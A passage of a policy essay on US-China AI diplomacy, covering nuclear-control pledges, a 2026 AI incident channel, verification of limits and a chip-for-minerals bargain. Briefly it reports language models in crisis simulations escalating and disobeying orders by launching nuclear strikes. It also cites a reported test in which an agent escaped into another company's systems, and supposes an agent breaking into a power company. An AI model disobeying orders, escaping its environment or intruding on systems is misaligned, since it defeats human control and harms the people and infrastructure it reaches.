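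At the United Nations in April 2018, China supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons. But its position paper defined them as weapons that work without any human control from start to finish, that nobody can stop once they start, that kill regardless of the target, and that teach themselves abilities beyond what people expect. Under that definition, the ban would not cover a drone with an off switch. Allen called the definition "bizarrely narrow" and thought such a ban would be useless, since it let China support restrictions without giving up anything it was developing.

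Allen didn't conclude that the warnings were insincere, because governments often deplore an arms race while taking part in it.

### The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to start official talks on AI, and their officials met in Geneva the following May. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reports that the Americans described an earlier round of talks as "candid and constructive" and the Chinese described it as "in-depth, professional, and constructive". The Geneva meeting produced no joint commitments. In September 2024, about 60 countries, including the United States but not China, endorsed principles for military AI at a conference in Seoul.

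Two months later Biden and Xi did agree that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to both governments' reports of their 16 November meeting in Lima. Both governments also said that countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly.

The statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. It would still allow AI to interpret satellite warnings of an attack or suggest targets to the person deciding, so some later accounts go too far when they describe it as a promise to keep AI out of nuclear command altogether. The statement also includes no way to check whether either side complies.

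### What Trump and Xi agreed in 2026

A few days after Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman announced that the two presidents had agreed to hold intergovernmental talks on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026) described the September round as the first official talks devoted only to AI since Trump returned to office. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was to lead the American side. An analysis on the website of Fudan University in Shanghai had predicted that the talks would lean towards export controls because trade negotiators were handling the subject.

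The clearest results came from Xi's visit to Washington on 23–25 September. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) lists a communication channel for AI incidents and an AI Dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November. The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), lists both in almost the same words.

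The main difference is that the American text uses "super intelligence", the term Trump now prefers for AI in general. The White House said Xi had agreed to use it, but the Chinese text still uses "AI". The Chinese text adds that the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible".

The third meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, is harder to assess because the two accounts differ. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent told an American television channel the presidents had agreed that people should always take part in military decisions made with AI. Such an agreement would go well beyond the 2024 statement. But Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) does not mention it, reporting only that Xi said the two countries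 should coordinate against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control".

Xi's remark is compatible with Bessent's account, and Chinese summaries of such meetings leave a lot out. But until Beijing confirms the agreement or the two governments publish a text, it is known only from an American description of a conversation. Bessent also first spoke of "any military decisions", then of "major" military actions, which might leave smaller attacks to machines.

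### Xi's speech in Shanghai

At the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, between the Beijing and Washington meetings, Xi argued against one-country control of AI before a much larger group of countries. The Associated Press' *China's Xi calls for step up of global effort in AI* (2026) presented the speech as a call for cooperation, made while American restrictions limited China's access to technology. South China Morning Post's *Xi Jinping says ‘one country’ cannot monopolise AI* (2026) took his attendance as a sign that AI had become central to China's geopolitical strategy.

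Poorer countries have good reason to take the offer seriously. They can't afford to train leading models, but they can run Chinese open-weight models without Beijing's permission. Xi's complaint about control by one country also describes a real problem for countries that need an American licence to buy the best chips.

The speech was also a bid for influence. According to Asia Times, China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries at the conference, most of them in the Global South. In 2025 it had proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation, based in Shanghai. Countries that build their public services on Chinese chips, cloud services and technical standards will find it expensive to switch suppliers. Xi has said since 2020 that he wants international production to depend more on China.

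Both readings are probably right, since a country can gain useful technology and a powerful supplier in the same deal. The terms will show which matters more, especially whether partners can run the systems without Chinese companies and also join American arrangements. Washington has weakened its position by reportedly planning to make countries choose. Trump also told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that he opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). That makes it easier for China to present itself as the country that wants rules. But partnerships with 28 other countries do little to reduce the chance of a war between China and the United States.

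### Why uses are easier to limit than capabilities

The two governments could try to limit what AI can do or only what they use it for. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) uses a nuclear treaty to explain why either limit is hard to check. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors could tell them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads.

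No such measurement exists for AI. A trained model is a file of numbers, and the same file can help plan deliveries or air strikes. Researchers can't yet read those numbers well enough to prove to a suspicious government what a model will do. Even if an inspector approved a model, the military could retrain it the next day.

Chips are easier to inspect than models. Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023 that AI chips occasionally record a fingerprint of the model they were training. Inspectors could later compare the fingerprints with a company's records to check whether the company had trained a larger model than the rules allowed. Big data centres also use so much electricity that they are hard to hide.

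The scheme works only if inspectors know where nearly all the chips are. Nvidia's and TSMC's sales records help while China relies on foreign chips, but they don't cover chips that Chinese factories make for Chinese customers. Technological autonomy therefore makes a limit on capability harder to check. Beijing would have to open its factories and data centres to foreigners, after years of trying to protect them from foreign interference.

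Because AI is dual-use, such a limit would also apply far beyond the armed forces. Inspectors would have to visit companies that serve banks and hospitals, and might learn their commercial secrets. A limit on one military use would not affect those companies. It would also be hard to check, but a government may have less reason to break it.

| Measure | What the other side could check | What each side would have to reveal |
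|---|---|---|
| People decide on nuclear use | Published doctrine and procedures, but not the software | In outline, how leaders receive warnings and give orders |
| Warnings about AI incidents | Whether a warning came in time and fitted the damage | A failure, and perhaps records of how a model behaved |
| Trading chips for minerals | Deliveries, through customs records and buyers | Who the buyers are and what they make |
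| A cap on AI training | Large data centres, if most chips are accounted for | Where the chips are and what companies train on them |

### Keeping people in charge of nuclear weapons

Both governments have a selfish reason to keep this promise, because neither leader wants a machine to start a nuclear war. Fujimoto and Benz describe an experiment in which five language models played national leaders in simulated crises. All five tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly, and most of them occasionally chose violent or nuclear attacks. In a later test of twelve newer models, some disobeyed orders by launching nuclear strikes. These were text simulations with commercial models, so they don't show how a military system would behave, but they are a good reason not to give one control of nuclear weapons.

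A government that wants people to control nuclear launches for its own protection doesn't have to trust its rival. If China secretly automated its launch decisions, the United States would usually gain nothing by doing the same. The exception is a government that fears an attack could kill its leaders before they can respond. The Soviet Union prepared for that situation by building Perimeter, a system that could pass on launch orders if the leadership was destroyed. Such systems would become more tempting if AI made a surprise attack more likely to succeed.

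The 2024 promise would be more useful if it also covered the information that leaders receive. A president with ten minutes to respond to an AI-generated warning has formal control but little chance to question the warning. In its 2022 nuclear policy review, the United States promised to keep a person "in the loop" for actions critical to informing or carrying out a president's decision. Yet Fujimoto and Benz note that the Pentagon plans to connect nuclear command to a wider network in which AI sorts incoming information.

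The two governments could agree that neither will treat an AI warning as proof of an attack until people have confirmed it from a separate source. They could explain their procedures without showing each other any software. Outsiders could not verify that officers followed the procedures in a crisis, so the agreement would reduce the risk of a mistake more than the risk of deliberate cheating.

### Warning each other about accidents

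An incident channel addresses a different danger, that one country will mistake the other's accident for an attack. A text published by Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, warns that governments could easily mistake AI-enabled cyber incidents for intentional escalation. The centre also cites a recent case in which an OpenAI agent, during testing, reportedly escaped into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese power company, Beijing might reasonably suspect the American government.

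A phone call alone might not remove that suspicion. Suppose Chinese officials think there is a 20 percent chance that the break-in was an accident, and Washington calls to say that it was. If the officials expect an innocent government to make such a call 90 percent of the time and a guilty one 50 percent of the time, the call should raise their estimate to only 31 percent. If Washington also sends technical records that a guilty government could produce 5 percent of the time, the estimate should rise to 82 percent.

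The most convincing records may also be the most sensitive, because they could show how the model works, which weaknesses it found and how American companies test their systems. To reveal less, a government could send only what the other side needs to stop the damage, such as when the agent escaped, which addresses it used and how to block it. The Chinese company could check those details against its own records.

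Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). There seems to be enough common ground for that. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Clare and colleagues, 2025) compares more than 40 policy documents from the two countries and finds overlapping concerns about the reliability and transparency of AI systems. Sharing a test for whether a model obeys a shutdown order reveals little, but a test for whether it can design a biological weapon is riskier to share because its questions may help someone build one.

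The channel's practical details are still unclear. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that there was no public information on who would staff it or how they would respond to a warning. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI Safety Dialog* finds that no single American institution is clearly responsible for evaluating models or reducing risks with China, and that China has a similar problem. An alert could therefore reach an official who has no authority over the company concerned.

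### Trading chips for minerals

Washington could promise Beijing a steady supply of certain AI chips in return for a steady supply of rare earths. The deal would build on the 2025 truce, and each government could check whether the goods had arrived. If they exchanged a year's supply in monthly instalments, a government that broke the deal could cheat the other of only about one month's goods.

The present arrangement is much vaguer. After the Washington summit the White House said it wanted rare-earth shipments to return to "appropriate levels", without giving a figure. American officials had already complained that deliveries were falling short, according to ChinaTechNews' *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026). A better agreement would list the tonnes of each material and the number of each type of chip, so that each side could tell when the other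 had broken it.

Even then, customs records can't show what happens to the goods after delivery. A chip sold to a Chinese internet company may be used for PLA work, and a magnet sold to an American motor manufacturer may end up in a missile. To reduce that risk, each government would want the names of the other's buyers and a right to check on them. American defence suppliers already worry about telling Beijing what they make, and Chinese companies would worry just as much about telling American inspectors.

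Beijing may not want enough chips for the bargain to work. Bessent said in November that China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200s because it was trying to build up its own suppliers. As Chinese chips improve and new mines open elsewhere, each side's offer will be worth less to the other. The bargain could still prevent sudden shortages for several years while both countries pursue autonomy, but it would be a poor basis for a permanent settlement.

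### The sceptics' reasons

Some Americans doubt that talks will change what China wants. *Predictability Without Breakthrough*, a paper from the conservative Heritage Foundation, concluded that the Beijing summit had produced few major new deals and left strategic competition unchanged. Trump has said he is reluctant to add guardrails that might weaken America's lead. Bessent considers that lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he says people are using in cyberattacks.

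China has also refused to talk at important moments. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the country, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. In July 2024, Beijing suspended nuclear arms-control talks in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan.

Chinese sceptics also have recent evidence for their doubts. Asia Times reports that Chinese commentators thought Washington wanted the September talks because it feared losing the AI race, and that they expected it to tighten its controls anyway. In November the Commerce Department announced new limits on renting chips to Chinese companies three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. Chinese officers have long complained that crisis hotlines make it safer for American ships and aircraft to operate close to China, much as a seat belt might encourage a driver to speed.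 Openness also hurts the weaker side more, because it shows an opponent where to apply pressure.

If Beijing distrusts Washington's aims, it could do more to shape the talks. Tsinghua CISS criticises Beijing for not publicly setting out a clear agenda, which has left the United States to propose many of the topics.

These objections are stronger against large bargains than against small precautions. Edelman, an American participant in unofficial talks between Brookings and Tsinghua, told Brookings that the dialogue rests on "mutual interest" instead of mutual trust. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, similarly argues that, despite their rivalry, the two governments should discuss the risk of losing control of advanced AI. Either government could want a warning that a dangerous program has escaped control, even if it distrusts the other's intentions.

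The incident channel would be safer if officials kept it separate from the trade negotiations. Bessent handles both, which gives the AI talks a senior American official with regular access to the Chinese side but also lets a dispute over chips or magnets interrupt the AI talks. The two governments could agree to keep answering incident calls whatever happens to tariffs, export controls or arms sales to Taiwan, since they would be most likely to mistake an accident for an attack during a crisis over one of these.
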